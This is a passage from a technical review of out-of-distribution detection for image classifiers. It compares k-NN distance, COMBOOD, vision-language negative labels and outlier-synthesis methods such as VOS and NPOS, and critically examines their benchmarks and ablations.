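| CIFAR-100 | Distant | 79.8% | 82.4% | 85.9% |

K-NN distance is ahead of energy in three of the four rows, but never by more than about three points.

#### COMBOOD

COMBOOD adds a k-NN score to a Mahalanobis score:

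$$s = -\sqrt{n}\,\log r_k(z) + \log \mathcal{N}(x;\,\mu,\, M + C I)$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, and a higher $s$ means the input is more in-distribution. The right-hand term is the log density of a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $M$. The constant $C$, set to 1, keeps small variances from dominating $s$. The k-NN term uses scaled penultimate features, while the Gaussian term uses the largest and smallest values that enter each activation layer, which retain some of the magnitude information that scaling removes.

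The k-NN term has the same form as the log of the density estimate, which is a constant minus $d \log r_k(z)$, where $d$ is the dimension. COMBOOD replaces $d$ with $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features. For 512 features, this amounts to assuming an effective dimension of about 23.

The combination doesn't help everywhere. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, it raised AUROC on SVHN from 84.2% to 97.7% but lowered it on MNIST from 82.4% to 77.7%. With ImageNet, Rajasekaran and colleagues report a small gain on near-OOD inputs, from 80.8% to 81.4%. However, they count iNaturalist as near-OOD, while more recent work treats it as far-OOD. The method did better in a practical test on 500 scanned documents, where it reduced errors from 79 to 39.

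#### How much the network matters

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) used OpenOOD's software to test 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet networks, all ResNet-50s but trained differently. SCALE, which rescales activations before computing an energy score, had the best average rank, at 5.15. GRAM, which compares statistics from many layers, was second at 6.54.

The kind of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of network and detector explained another 21%. SCALE and several other leading detectors did best or nearly best on the standard network, on which their developers had probably tuned them, but often did worse on other networks. Krumpl and colleagues therefore recommend methods based on distances or feature statistics, including k-NN distance, for networks trained in unusual ways or with heavy regularisation.

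OOD detection tended to improve with classifier accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the standard network, and declined slightly above that level.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on smaller image datasets. They included NNGuide, which combines neighbour similarity with the classifier's confidence, but not plain k-NN distance. On convolutional networks, energy and the largest logit were the best scores for detecting near-OOD inputs, while scores based on feature geometry, including NNGuide, became more competitive as the inputs grew more distant. Fine-tuned vision transformers didn't follow this pattern.

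### How many alarms are right

Even with a low FPR95, most alarms can be wrong. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD and that the detector has the 38.47% FPR95 of the contrastive ImageNet network. It catches about 62 of the 100 OOD inputs, misses 38 and flags 495 ID inputs. Only 62 of 557 alarms are right, which is about 11%. The share changes greatly with the number of OOD inputs:

| OOD inputs among 10,000 | Caught | Missed | ID inputs flagged | Alarms that are right |
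|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 500 | 1% |
| 100 | 62 | 38 | 495 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 615 | 385 | 450 | 58% |

A better score would not solve this problem on its own. With 100 OOD inputs, even a detector that caught all of them would raise 595 alarms at this threshold, and only 17% would be right. To raise that share, the developer has to flag fewer ID inputs, which usually means missing more OOD ones. FPR95 is measured at only one threshold, so it can't show how many more.

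The detector can still be worth using if each check takes little effort. In the example with 100 OOD inputs, it reduces the OOD share of accepted inputs from 1% to 0.4%, but requires 557 checks.

### Near-OOD inputs

The detector's most serious weakness is inputs that closely resemble the ID classes. On the contrastive CIFAR-10 network of Sun and colleagues, k-NN distance had an average FPR95 of 11.07% on the five standard datasets but 38.83% on CIFAR-100. SSD+ did worse on CIFAR-100, at 45.50%.

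Rozumnyi and colleagues built a much harder test from ImageNet. An earlier project had rechecked all 50,000 validation pictures and assigned no class to 2,597 of them. Two annotators independently examined each of these, using reverse image search and comparisons with similar ImageNet classes, and a third helped settle disagreements. They found 655 pictures of identifiable things outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet labels as an electric ray.

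With the best of the 21 scores for each of eight classifiers, the lowest FPR95 was 64.4%, from a network with 6.7 billion parameters. An ordinary ResNet-50 had 80.2%. In the base-rate example, a detector with an FPR95 of 80.2% would catch only 20 of the 100 OOD inputs, and about 4% of its alarms would be right. With 655 pictures, the sampling error is below four points, far too small to explain the difference from easier tests. On NINCO, another carefully checked set of OOD pictures, the best score on one of the same networks had an FPR95 of 16.9%, compared with 65.0% here.

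These pictures are unusually difficult because the people who assembled the dataset had already accepted each one as an example of an ImageNet class. More than half show a close relative of the labelled class, such as a different breed. The result therefore suggests that the detector can miss fine distinctions, but it is not an estimate of performance on typical OOD inputs.

#### Comparing pictures with names

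One possible repair uses a vision-language model, which maps pictures and text into the same feature space. The detector compares the picture with the names of the ID classes and also with "negative" names, which describe things outside those classes. Its score is

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_c e^{\cos(x,\,t_c)/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{\cos(x,\,t_c)/\tau} + \sum_m e^{\cos(x,\,\hat t_m)/\tau}}$$

where $t_c$ are the vectors for the ID names, $\hat t_m$ are those for the negative names, and $\tau$ is 0.01. A low score suggests that the input is OOD. Suppose a picture has a cosine similarity of 0.30 to "electric ray" and 0.33 to "Denison barb", and no other name matters. The score is $e^{30}/(e^{30}+e^{33})$, or about 0.05, so the detector flags the picture. Without "Denison barb" in the list, the score would be 1.

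Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a large language model for 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class and used them as negative names. The average FPR95 over eight vision-language models was 58.6%, and the best model reached about 51%. When they used the true names of the OOD pictures instead, the average fell to 13.8%. Nobody would have those names in advance, so this isn't a usable detector, but it shows that the models' features contained most of the necessary information and that the difficulty was knowing which names to compare the pictures with.

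### Classes of unequal density

A single distance threshold is the same for all classes, even if some form tight clusters and others are spread out. Suppose valid pictures of one class have k-NN distances of about 0.1, and those of another have distances of about 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 accepts both classes, but it also accepts an OOD picture near the tight class with a distance of 0.3, three times the usual distance there. A threshold of 0.2 would reject that picture, but also the entire spread-out class. A developer would see many false alarms in some classes and almost none in others.

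A locally adapted likelihood ratio addresses this by comparing the density around the input with the density around its neighbours. If $z'$ is a nearby reference vector and $d$ is the effective dimension of the region, then

$$\log\frac{\hat p(z')}{\hat p(z)} = d\,\log\frac{r_k(z)}{r_k(z')}$$

In the example, the ratio of distances is 0.3/0.1 = 3 for the OOD picture and 0.5/0.5 = 1 for a valid picture from the spread-out class. The ratio therefore correctly ranks the OOD picture as more unusual, while plain distance ranks the valid picture as more unusual because 0.5 is larger than 0.3.

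The local outlier factor uses a similar comparison, and Sun and colleagues tested it on their contrastive CIFAR-10 network. Its average FPR95 was 40.06%, compared with 11.07% for plain k-NN distance. CIFAR-10 has equally large classes, and contrastive training may have made them about equally compact. If so, there would be little to correct, and dividing by a second estimated distance would mostly add error. A local ratio may still help on data with very uneven classes, but this result is a good reason to try plain distance first.

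A simpler alternative is to set a separate threshold for each predicted class. This requires enough held-out examples of every class, which may be hard to find for rare classes.

### Irrelevant dimensions

K-NN distance gives every feature the same weight, including those that don't help separate ID from OOD inputs. Suppose 100 irrelevant features each add 0.01 on average to the squared distance between two pictures. Their total is about 1, and it typically varies by about 0.14 if the differences are independent and normally distributed. If an OOD picture differs by 0.3 in the one relevant feature, that difference adds only 0.09, which is less than the ordinary variation. With ten irrelevant features, the typical variation would be about 0.045, and the difference would be easier to detect.

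Li and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance on four ImageNet networks. They found the main directions of variation in the features of both ID and OOD images, then kept whichever number of directions between 32 and 256 gave the highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than ten points on average. However, the directions that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what OOD inputs to expect can't choose them this way.

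Ghosal and colleagues' Subspace Nearest Neighbor method needs no OOD data because it selects the relevant features for each class while the network trains.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried a repair that needs no retraining, in which they kept only the main directions of variation in the ID features. On convolutional networks, this improved NNGuide and two other geometric scores in 70% to 80% of comparisons. But some OOD inputs stand out mainly in the discarded directions, as the handwritten digits did in Peng and colleagues' experiments, so developers who try this repair should check the results on several kinds of OOD input.

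### Distance ignores the classifier's confidence

An input can have close neighbours in the reference set and still get the wrong class. Krumpl and colleagues measured how well different scores separate correctly classified ID pictures, misclassified ID pictures and OOD pictures. These are the average AUROCs over their 56 networks:

| Comparison | Softmax confidence | k-NN distance |
|---|---|---|
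| Correctly classified ID and OOD | 90.72% | 89.13% |
| Misclassified ID and OOD | 67.70% | 83.96% |
| Correctly classified and misclassified ID | 84.75% | 63.15% |

Softmax confidence often fails to distinguish misclassified in-distribution pictures from out-of-distribution ones. This happens much less often with k-NN distance, but k-NN distance is only slightly better than chance at finding the classifier's mistakes. A user deciding whether to trust an answer needs to detect both out-of-distribution inputs and misclassifications, so they should check the classifier's confidence even when the distance is acceptable.

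NNGuide, which Park, Jung and Teoh published in 2023, combines the two. It multiplies a confidence score by the input's average similarity to its nearest reference vectors, giving more weight to neighbours that the classifier is confident about. To score high, an input needs a confident prediction and similar, confidently classified neighbours. NNGuide was among the best detectors by average rank in the tests by Krumpl and colleagues. In the comparison by Rozumnyi and colleagues, it had the lowest FPR95 on only one of the 15 collections, Places.

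Li and colleagues are sceptical of such combinations. Adding softmax confidence to Mahalanobis distance improved detection for some networks on Textures, but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000. If the encoder gives an OOD picture the same features as an ID picture, the combined score can't distinguish them, because softmax confidence is also calculated from those features.

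#### A result from text

Confidence can fail badly on text too. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained on Multi-NLI to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy on ID data was 96.3%. On sentence pairs from two other datasets, scores based on the model's uncertainty had an FPR95 above 95% (SNLI) and above 92% (QNLI), which is about what random scores would give.

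The model may be right to answer confidently on SNLI, which uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI and is OOD only in that it comes from a different source. QNLI is a fairer test because its task is different: deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The experiment shows a weakness of the alternative, but it didn't include k-NN distance, so it doesn't establish that distance would do better on text.

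### Errors in the reference set

K-NN distance doesn't use labels, so giving a reference picture the wrong ID label has no direct effect on the score. Wrong labels can still do harm during training, because the encoder learns from them. OOD pictures in the reference set can make similar OOD inputs look familiar. One such picture is enough when $k = 1$, but a larger $k$ requires at least $k$ similar pictures, or fewer if valid ID pictures are also nearby.

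The 655 pictures that Rozumnyi and colleagues found make up 1.3% of ImageNet's validation set. If the training set contained the same share, about 17,000 of its 1.28 million pictures would show something outside the 1,000 classes. The 655 pictures cover 522 subjects, so if the 17,000 were spread evenly over the same subjects, there would be about 32 of each. That is too few to matter much for $k = 1{,}000$ but plenty for $k = 10$.

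Errors in the held-out set can also raise the threshold, as outliers did in the rock dataset. Suppose 131 of 10,000 held-out pictures are OOD and have the largest distances. A threshold that flags 5% of the set would flag these 131 and only 369 valid pictures, or 3.7% of the valid ones. A threshold meant to flag 1% would flag no valid pictures, and the detector would miss more OOD inputs than the developer intended. The actual effect would probably be smaller, because most of the OOD pictures in ImageNet don't have unusual scores.

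Developers who inspect only the pictures with the largest distances will miss out-of-distribution pictures that resemble in-distribution ones. They also shouldn't automatically delete every picture that looks doubtful, because 962 of the 2,597 pictures without a class turned out to show one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Several standard OOD test collections contain pictures of ImageNet classes. A detector that correctly accepts these pictures gets a worse FPR95, so some of the errors counted against detectors in published results come from mislabelled test images.

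### Inputs altered to look ordinary

People can also deliberately change an OOD input so that its features resemble those of ID inputs, and the change may be too small to notice. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) reports that several detectors that work on already trained networks performed worse than chance on deliberately altered inputs.

K-NN distance has no built-in protection against small pixel changes chosen to fool it, because such changes may move the feature vector a long way. Adding a second encoder makes these changes harder to find, since they have to fool both networks, but it offers no guarantee. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained classifiers with a provable upper limit on their confidence for slightly altered OOD inputs. A similar guarantee for k-NN distance would require limiting how far a small pixel change can move the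 feature vector.

An ordinary FPR95 is therefore no evidence of security. It describes inputs that nobody has altered to avoid detection.

### Does distance answer the right question?

Li and colleagues argue that these failures have a common cause. A distance-based detector measures how far an input's features are from those seen in training, but the user wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. The detector can therefore miss an input from an unknown class whose features are familiar, or flag a rare but valid input whose features are unusual.

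A network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks illustrates the first case. It can separate these three classes without learning the difference between a cat and a dog. When dogs were the OOD inputs, their features overlapped heavily with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, close to chance. The experiment didn't include k-NN distance, but it would face the same overlap.

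To estimate how much of the detection error comes from the features, researchers trained a linear classifier on features from both ID and OOD examples. Ordinary detectors don't have access to OOD examples, but even with them the classifier could not separate the two groups completely. On ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC was still more than five points below 100% for the largest encoder, a DINOv2 network. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible and say that no feature-based method can avoid it.

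That claim is too strong. A linear classifier can only separate features with a flat boundary, so the experiment doesn't set a strict limit on what k-NN distance can achieve. If the ID features form a ring around the OOD features, for example, k-NN distance easily separates the two groups, although no straight line can. The experiment is still good evidence that supervised features often lack the necessary information.

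The second case, valid inputs with unusual features, also occurs in practice. Rainey and colleagues' detector often flagged clean radar images that their networks usually classified correctly. If the user only wants to know whether the classifier will be right, most of these alarms are false. Li and colleagues make the same point about images from a new hospital, for which a model that still works may be more useful than an alarm.

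A better density estimate would not remove the problem, because the best decision also depends on where OOD inputs fall, which cannot be learned from ID data alone. Li and colleagues showed this using the features of an ImageNet network. They modelled each class as a Gaussian, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with one that has the same variance in every direction. OOD detection steadily improved, even though the model fitted the ID data less and less well.

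This last result also favours k-NN distance, which treats all directions equally and doesn't need an accurate density to be useful. The objection is strongest against the claim that the detector recognises unknown classes in general, and weaker against the more limited practice of using a large distance as a sign that the training data contain few similar examples and that someone should check the answer. A small distance should not count as evidence that the input belongs to a known class.

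The objection also depends on the encoder. Most of the criticism concerns networks trained only to separate the ID classes, but a k-NN detector can use any encoder. Using a more broadly trained encoder only partly resolves the objection. The frozen DINOv2 network detected pictures from other domains well but detected new classes within the same domain poorly.

A more direct approach is to train the classifier with an extra class for OOD inputs, but this requires suitable examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class because they resemble cups, but it was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

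## Making artificial outliers around sparse training features

An ordinary classifier never trains on inputs it should reject, so it doesn't learn to be less confident outside the ID data. Outlier Exposure, a 2018 method, trains the classifier on real pictures as outliers and tests it on other outliers. Developers then have to find a varied collection of pictures and remove any that belong to an ID class. In a specialised field such as tissue slides, they may not find a suitable collection.

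Another option is to make artificial outliers from the ID data. Generating whole pictures is difficult, so the simplest methods generate feature vectors instead. This takes only a random draw of a few hundred numbers, but the encoder may not map any real picture to the resulting vector.

### Outliers from the tails of a Gaussian

*VOS* (virtual outlier synthesis; Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the penultimate-layer features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. It keeps 1,000 recent feature vectors per class and uses them to calculate a mean for each class and a single covariance matrix shared by all classes. It then draws 10,000 random vectors from each class's Gaussian and keeps the least likely one as a synthetic outlier. A small extra network learns to tell outliers from ID features by their energy scores, and its output later serves as the OOD score.

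These outliers lie only slightly farther from the class mean than typical draws do. With 512 features, a typical draw lies about 22.6 standard deviations from the mean, because small deviations in many directions add up. The least likely of 10,000 draws lies at about 25.3, which is 12% farther out. If the features were Gaussian, about one in 10,000 valid pictures would also lie that far out, so the method would be using rare valid samples as examples of OOD data.

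Du and colleagues compared several kinds of outlier on an object detector, a network that finds and labels the objects in a picture. It trained on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, and the OOD objects came from MS-COCO, another collection of everyday scenes:

| Outliers used in training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 83.69% |
| ID features with Gaussian noise added | 68.02% |
| Gaussian noise alone | 85.98% |
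| VOS | 88.70% |
| Real pictures from another dataset | 90.18% |

VOS performed almost as well as using real outliers. Noise unrelated to the ID data gave nearly half of the improvement, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on placing outliers near the edge of a class. Adding noise to ordinary ID features did much worse than using no outliers, possibly because many of the noisy vectors still looked like valid features.

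On image classification with CIFAR-10, VOS had an average FPR95 of 24.87% on one network and 22.47% on another, compared with 33.01% and 27.44% for the energy score without outlier training.

VOS's weakness is that it assumes features are Gaussian, and the features Sun and colleagues tested failed a normality test. In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) also object that real anomalies may have structure that a simple distribution misses. Their method creates outliers by starting at a class mean and moving along directions in which the features vary little. It stops at a Mahalanobis distance between the 95th and 99th percentiles of a calibration set, so that the outliers can be distinguished from ID features but are not too easy to recognise.

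### Outliers around boundary samples

Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, use k-NN distance in place of a fitted Gaussian. Their method, NPOS, repeats the following steps during training:

1. Store recent feature vectors for each class and scale them to length 1.
2. Calculate the k-NN distance of each stored vector to the others in its class.
3. Keep the vectors with the largest distances as boundary samples.
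4. Make $p$ candidates around each boundary sample by adding Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every feature.
5. Keep the candidate with the largest k-NN distance as a synthetic outlier.
6. Train a small network, $\phi$, to separate the outliers from the ID features.

In the earlier example of five reference points on a circle, at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 degrees, the boundary samples with $k=2$ are the points at 0 and 20 degrees. Suppose the noise around the point at 20 degrees produces candidates at 17, 23 and 28 degrees. Their k-NN distances are 0.052, 0.140 and 0.226, so NPOS keeps the candidate at 28 degrees. The one at 17 degrees lies between two reference points, so it would have been a poor example of an outlier. Step 5 sets no upper limit on the distance, so NPOS would have chosen a candidate at 90 degrees over all three.

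The loss in step 6 is

$$R_{\text{open}} = \text{mean}_v \log\left(1+e^{\phi(v)}\right) + \text{mean}_x \log\left(1+e^{-\phi(h(x))}\right)$$

where $v$ runs over the outliers and $h(x)$ over the ID features. An outlier with $\phi(v)=2$ adds 2.13 to its mean, while one with $\phi(v)=-2$ adds only 0.13. For ID features the signs are reversed. The total training loss is the classification loss plus $\alpha R_{\text{open}}$, with $\alpha = 0.1$ in the experiments that train a network from scratch.

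The classification loss also differs from that of an ordinary classifier. Each class is represented by a vector called a prototype, and the logit $f_j$ is the cosine similarity between the picture's features and prototype $j$. Cross-entropy on these logits makes the features of each class more compact by pulling them towards the class's prototype. The prototypes are the encoded class names when NPOS fine-tunes CLIP, a vision-language model, and running averages of the class features when it trains a network from scratch.

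#### The score in use is not a distance to neighbours

NPOS uses k-NN distance only to make outliers. In use, it scores an input by the largest softmax probability over the prototypes:

$$S(x) = \max_j \frac{e^{f_j(x)/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{f_c(x)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature and a low score suggests that the input is OOD. Two inputs can have the same score at very different distances from the ID data. Suppose there are two classes and $\tau = 0.1$. One input has cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the prototypes, and another has 0.3 and −0.1. Both score 0.98 because the difference is 0.4 in each case, but the first is 26 degrees from its nearest prototype and the second is 73 degrees away. If the ID features lie close to the prototypes, k-NN distance would easily tell these inputs apart.

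The detector doesn't use $\phi$ after training either, so the outliers can help only by changing the encoder. Good results for NPOS therefore support k-NN distance as a selection rule but not as a detection score.

### The rejection-sampling argument

Tao and colleagues justify the method as a form of rejection sampling, which draws candidates from an easy distribution and discards some of them so that the rest follow the desired one. Here the easy distribution comes from choosing a training feature at random and adding Gaussian noise. The density of the resulting candidates is

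$$\hat p(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathcal{N}\left(v;\, h(x_i),\, \sigma^2 I\right)$$

which is itself an estimate of the ID density. The desired distribution is the part of $\hat p$ where the density is at most some threshold $\beta$:

$$q(v) = \begin{cases} \hat p(v)/Z & \text{if } \hat p(v) \le \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $Z$ is the share of $\hat p$ in the sparse region. Rejection sampling accepts a candidate with probability $q(v)/(M\hat p(v))$, where $M$ is the largest value that $q/\hat p$ can take. That value is $1/Z$, so the acceptance probability is 1 in the sparse region and 0 elsewhere. The rule is therefore to keep every candidate whose estimated density is at most $\beta$.

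With equal weight on outliers and ID features, the best possible classifier has its boundary where $\hat p(v) = \beta$. However, the sampling is slow because the method must estimate the density of every candidate and, if $Z$ is 5%, discards 19 of every 20. Tao and colleagues start from boundary samples to avoid discarding so many candidates.

The shortcut changes the distribution of the outliers, so the argument explains where the idea came from but doesn't describe the method that produced the results. NPOS never makes candidates around the other training features, even though some of their noisy copies would also fall in sparse regions. It also doesn't use the threshold $\beta$. It keeps the farthest of the $p$ candidates around each boundary sample, even if they all lie in a dense region, and discards the rest, even if they all lie in a sparse one. The kept candidates are therefore more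 extreme than a random draw from $q$, and the learned boundary isn't guaranteed to follow a level set of the ID density.

Even in the exact version, samples from $q$ may include features that a rare valid picture would produce, because, apart from the added noise, $q$ is the sparse part of the ID distribution.

### What the settings select

For networks trained from scratch, Tao and colleagues used these settings:

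| | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored features per class | 600 | 1,000 |
| $k$ | 300 | 400 |
| Boundary samples per class | 200 | 300 |
| Noise variance $\sigma^2$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

ImageNet-100 consists of 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so a full store of 600 features per class must include some images twice, with features from different points in training.

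NPOS uses neighbours from the same class, according to the paper's appendix. On CIFAR-10, each stored vector has 599 others in its class, so the distance to the 300th nearest is the median of all 599 distances. As with the large $k$ for ImageNet, this distance mostly reflects how far the vector is from its class as a whole. The boundary samples also make up a third of the stored vectors, so many of them may not be near any edge.

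Suppose a class of ships has 400 pictures taken from the side and 200 taken from above, and the features form two tight groups. With $k = 300$, a picture from the side has a small k-NN distance because it has 399 close neighbours. A picture from above has only 199, so its 300th neighbour is in the other group and its distance is large. The 200 boundary samples are then exactly the 200 pictures from above, including those in the dense middle of their group. The final filter has the same problem, because a candidate in the middle of the smaller group is also far from its 300th neighbour. NPOS could therefore produce outliers that look just like valid pictures of ships from above. With $k = 50$, it would instead select samples at the edges of both groups.

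#### How large the noise is

The CIFAR networks have 512 features in the penultimate layer. Noise with a variance of 0.1 in each feature has a typical length of $\sqrt{512 \times 0.1}$, or about 7.2. This noise is nearly perpendicular to the feature vector it is added to, so the angle by which it turns the vector depends on the vector's length. A vector of length 50 turns by about 8 degrees, one of length 10 by about 36 degrees, and one of length 1 by about 82 degrees. At length 1, it would hardly matter which boundary sample the method had started from.

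The equations in the paper scale the features to length 1 for the k-NN distances but add the noise to the unscaled features. Tao and colleagues don't give the typical length of those features, so the published variance doesn't determine how far the outliers lie from the data. Anyone reproducing the method should first measure the lengths and check whether the code treats 0.1 as the variance or the standard deviation. If 0.1 is the standard deviation, the noise would have a length of only about 2.3.

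The candidates also need scaling to length 1 before the final filter. Otherwise the filter would compare, for example, candidates of length 20 with reference vectors of length 1, and would mostly choose the longest candidate regardless of its direction.

The number of outliers is also unclear. One per boundary sample would give hundreds per class, but Tao and colleagues used six per class for VOS in the ImageNet-100 comparison and say they matched that number to their own method.

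### How much the selection rule contributes

NPOS changes both the outliers and the classification loss, so a plain comparison with VOS can't show which change helped. Tao and colleagues therefore also tested VOS+, which combines VOS's Gaussian outliers with NPOS's classification loss, and a version of NPOS with ordinary cross-entropy. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet-100 and measured the average FPR95 over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures:

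| Classification loss | Gaussian outliers | Outliers around boundary samples |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 19.16% (VOS) | 17.94% |
| Compact features | 15.08% (VOS+) | 5.76% (NPOS) |

The outliers around boundary samples lowered FPR95 by only 1.2 points with cross-entropy, compared with 9.3 points with compact features. The paper's headline improvement of 13.4 points compares NPOS with the original VOS, so it includes the effect of the better features.

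The small gain with cross-entropy is uncertain. The FPR95 of VOS had a standard deviation of 1.1 points over five runs, and Tao and colleagues report only one figure for NPOS with cross-entropy. The VOS results also appear to contain a copying error, since the figures for SUN and Places are identical and the four datasets average 20.2%, not the reported 19.16%. Plain k-NN distance had an FPR95 of 17.91% on a CLIP network fine-tuned with cross-entropy and no outliers, which is about the same as NPOS with cross-entropy.

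The 5.76% for NPOS is from a favourable run. Its five-run mean was 7.43%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The mean is still far below 15.08%, but the paper reports no repeated runs for VOS+.

Tao and colleagues say compact features make the density estimates more reliable. Another possible reason is that noise of a given size is more likely to move a candidate outside a compact class than a spread-out one. In that case, adding noise to any member of the class might work about as well as adding it to boundary samples. If a class collapsed completely, k-NN distance couldn't identify any boundary samples, but the noisy copies would still lie outside the class.

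#### The full ImageNet

The advantage over VOS+ mostly disappears when all 1,000 ImageNet classes are ID. These are the FPR95 figures for CLIP networks fine-tuned in the same way:

| OOD data | k-NN distance, no outliers | VOS+ | NPOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 29.17% | 28.99% | 16.58% |
| SUN | 35.62% | 36.88% | 43.77% |
| Places | 39.61% | 38.39% | 45.27% |
| Textures | 64.35% | 61.02% | 46.12% |
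| Average FPR95 | 42.19% | 41.32% | 37.93% |
| Average AUROC | 90.97% | 91.19% | 91.22% |

NPOS had the lowest average FPR95, but it did worse than both alternatives on the two scene datasets. Its average AUROC was only 0.03 points above that of VOS+ and 0.25 points above that of plain k-NN distance. CLIP without fine-tuning reached 90.62% by comparing images with the class names, but it classified ID images much less accurately.

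#### Networks trained from scratch

NPOS had an average FPR95 of 10.16% on CIFAR-10 and 40.77% on CIFAR-100, compared with 27.88% and 68.18% for VOS. These tests don't include VOS+. The detectors without outlier training also used networks trained with cross-entropy for 100 epochs, while NPOS trained with its compact loss for 500. Sun and colleagues had already reached 11.07% on CIFAR-10 using contrastive features and plain k-NN distance, without artificial outliers, so most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 may come from the features.

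The averages again combine very different results on individual datasets. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, NPOS had a much lower FPR95 than VOS on SVHN (17.98% versus 76.55%) but a much higher one on Places (80.41% versus 29.95%).

### What the ablations test

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to find out what that part contributes. The clearest one for NPOS changes when the outlier loss begins. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-100 lasts 20 passes through the data:

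| Outlier loss begins at pass | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.36% |
| 5 | 5.79% |
| 10 | 5.76% |
| 15 | 16.21% |
| 20 | 32.68% |

Starting outlier training at pass 20 in effect means skipping it, so the 32.68% from that run is the best available estimate of what the compact loss achieves alone. By that estimate, the outliers lower the figure to 5.76%. Gaussian outliers already lower it to 15.08%, according to the VOS+ result. Starting outlier training at the very beginning is slightly worse than waiting, perhaps because the early features don't yet separate the classes.

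The results are less clear for the parts that use k-NN distance. Tao and colleagues varied $k$ from 100 to 500 and found little effect. Searching for neighbours across all classes instead of within one gave an FPR95 of 7.99%, close to the five-run mean of the standard version. If these different definitions of "sparse" work about equally well, either they select similar features or the selection matters less than the argument for the method implies.

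FPR95 was 10.63% with 100 boundary samples per class and 6.12% with 300. The difference is several times the standard deviation between runs, although Tao and colleagues call the method insensitive to this setting. Using only the sparsest features made detection worse, but with fewer boundary samples the method may also have produced fewer outliers. Replacing the boundary samples with randomly chosen training features would have tested directly whether sparseness matters, but no experiment did this.

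#### The final distance filter

No experiment isolates step 5, which keeps the farthest candidate. That would require a version with one candidate per boundary sample, or a random choice among the candidates. The smallest number that Tao and colleagues tried was 600:

| Candidates per boundary sample | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| 600 | 19.26% |
| 800 | 10.75% |
| 1,000 | 5.76% |
| 1,200 | 8.72% |
| 1,400 | 10.59% |

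A better choice of candidate can hardly explain these results, even though they look like strong evidence that the filter matters. If the candidates' distances are roughly normally distributed, the largest of 600 is on average about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 1,000 is about 3.2. The selected outliers would therefore be almost equally far away in both cases, yet FPR95 fell by 13.5 points from 600 to 1,000 candidates. The rise in FPR95 beyond 1,000 candidates is just as hard to explain. Some other difference between the runs may be responsible, and the first check would be to repeat each setting with several random seeds.

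Tao and colleagues tried noise variances from 0.01 to 10 and found that detection got worse when the variance was very large. They suggest that the outliers then overlap with ID data, but this explanation is also doubtful. In 512 dimensions, noise with a variance of 10 has a length of about 72, so it would normally carry a vector far away from all the ID features. It seems more likely that such outliers are too easy to recognise, so the network learns little from them. An upper distance limit, such as the one Karzanov and Detyniecki use, is meant to prevent this.

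### Later tests by other researchers

Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested NPOS and VOS as rivals to their own method. They also included CIDER, which trains compact features with a contrastive loss but uses no outliers. All three methods fine-tuned an already trained network for 20 passes, and these are the average FPR95 figures:

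| ID data | CIDER | VOS | NPOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.28% | 42.37% | 14.39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.64% | 58.55% | 51.41% |
| ImageNet | 46.31% | 45.96% | 50.41% |

NPOS clearly did better than VOS on both CIFAR datasets, although VOS had a standard deviation of 21 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, NPOS did worse than VOS, including on AUROC (83.45% compared with 87.92%). The comparison with CIDER is more informative about the outliers, because NPOS and CIDER both train compact features. NPOS was about two points better than CIDER on CIFAR-10, two points worse on CIFAR-100 and four points worse on ImageNet.

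Li and Zhang did not work on the NPOS paper, but their test isn't neutral because it compares NPOS with their own method, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Their method had the lowest average FPR95 on all three datasets. NPOS may also need more than 20 passes when it starts from an ordinary classifier, since Tao and colleagues used 500 when training networks from scratch.

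*OpenOOD v1.5*, a 2023 benchmark, found a similar pattern on near-OOD inputs. NPOS had a higher AUROC than VOS on CIFAR-10 but a lower one on CIFAR-100 and on a 200-class version of ImageNet. Two of the benchmark's authors also worked on NPOS, so the unfavourable results are less likely to reflect bias against it. *AOE* (Wan and Jiang, 2026) also lists results for both methods, but its near-OOD averages on CIFAR-10 equal the benchmark's, so they were probably copied rather than measured again.

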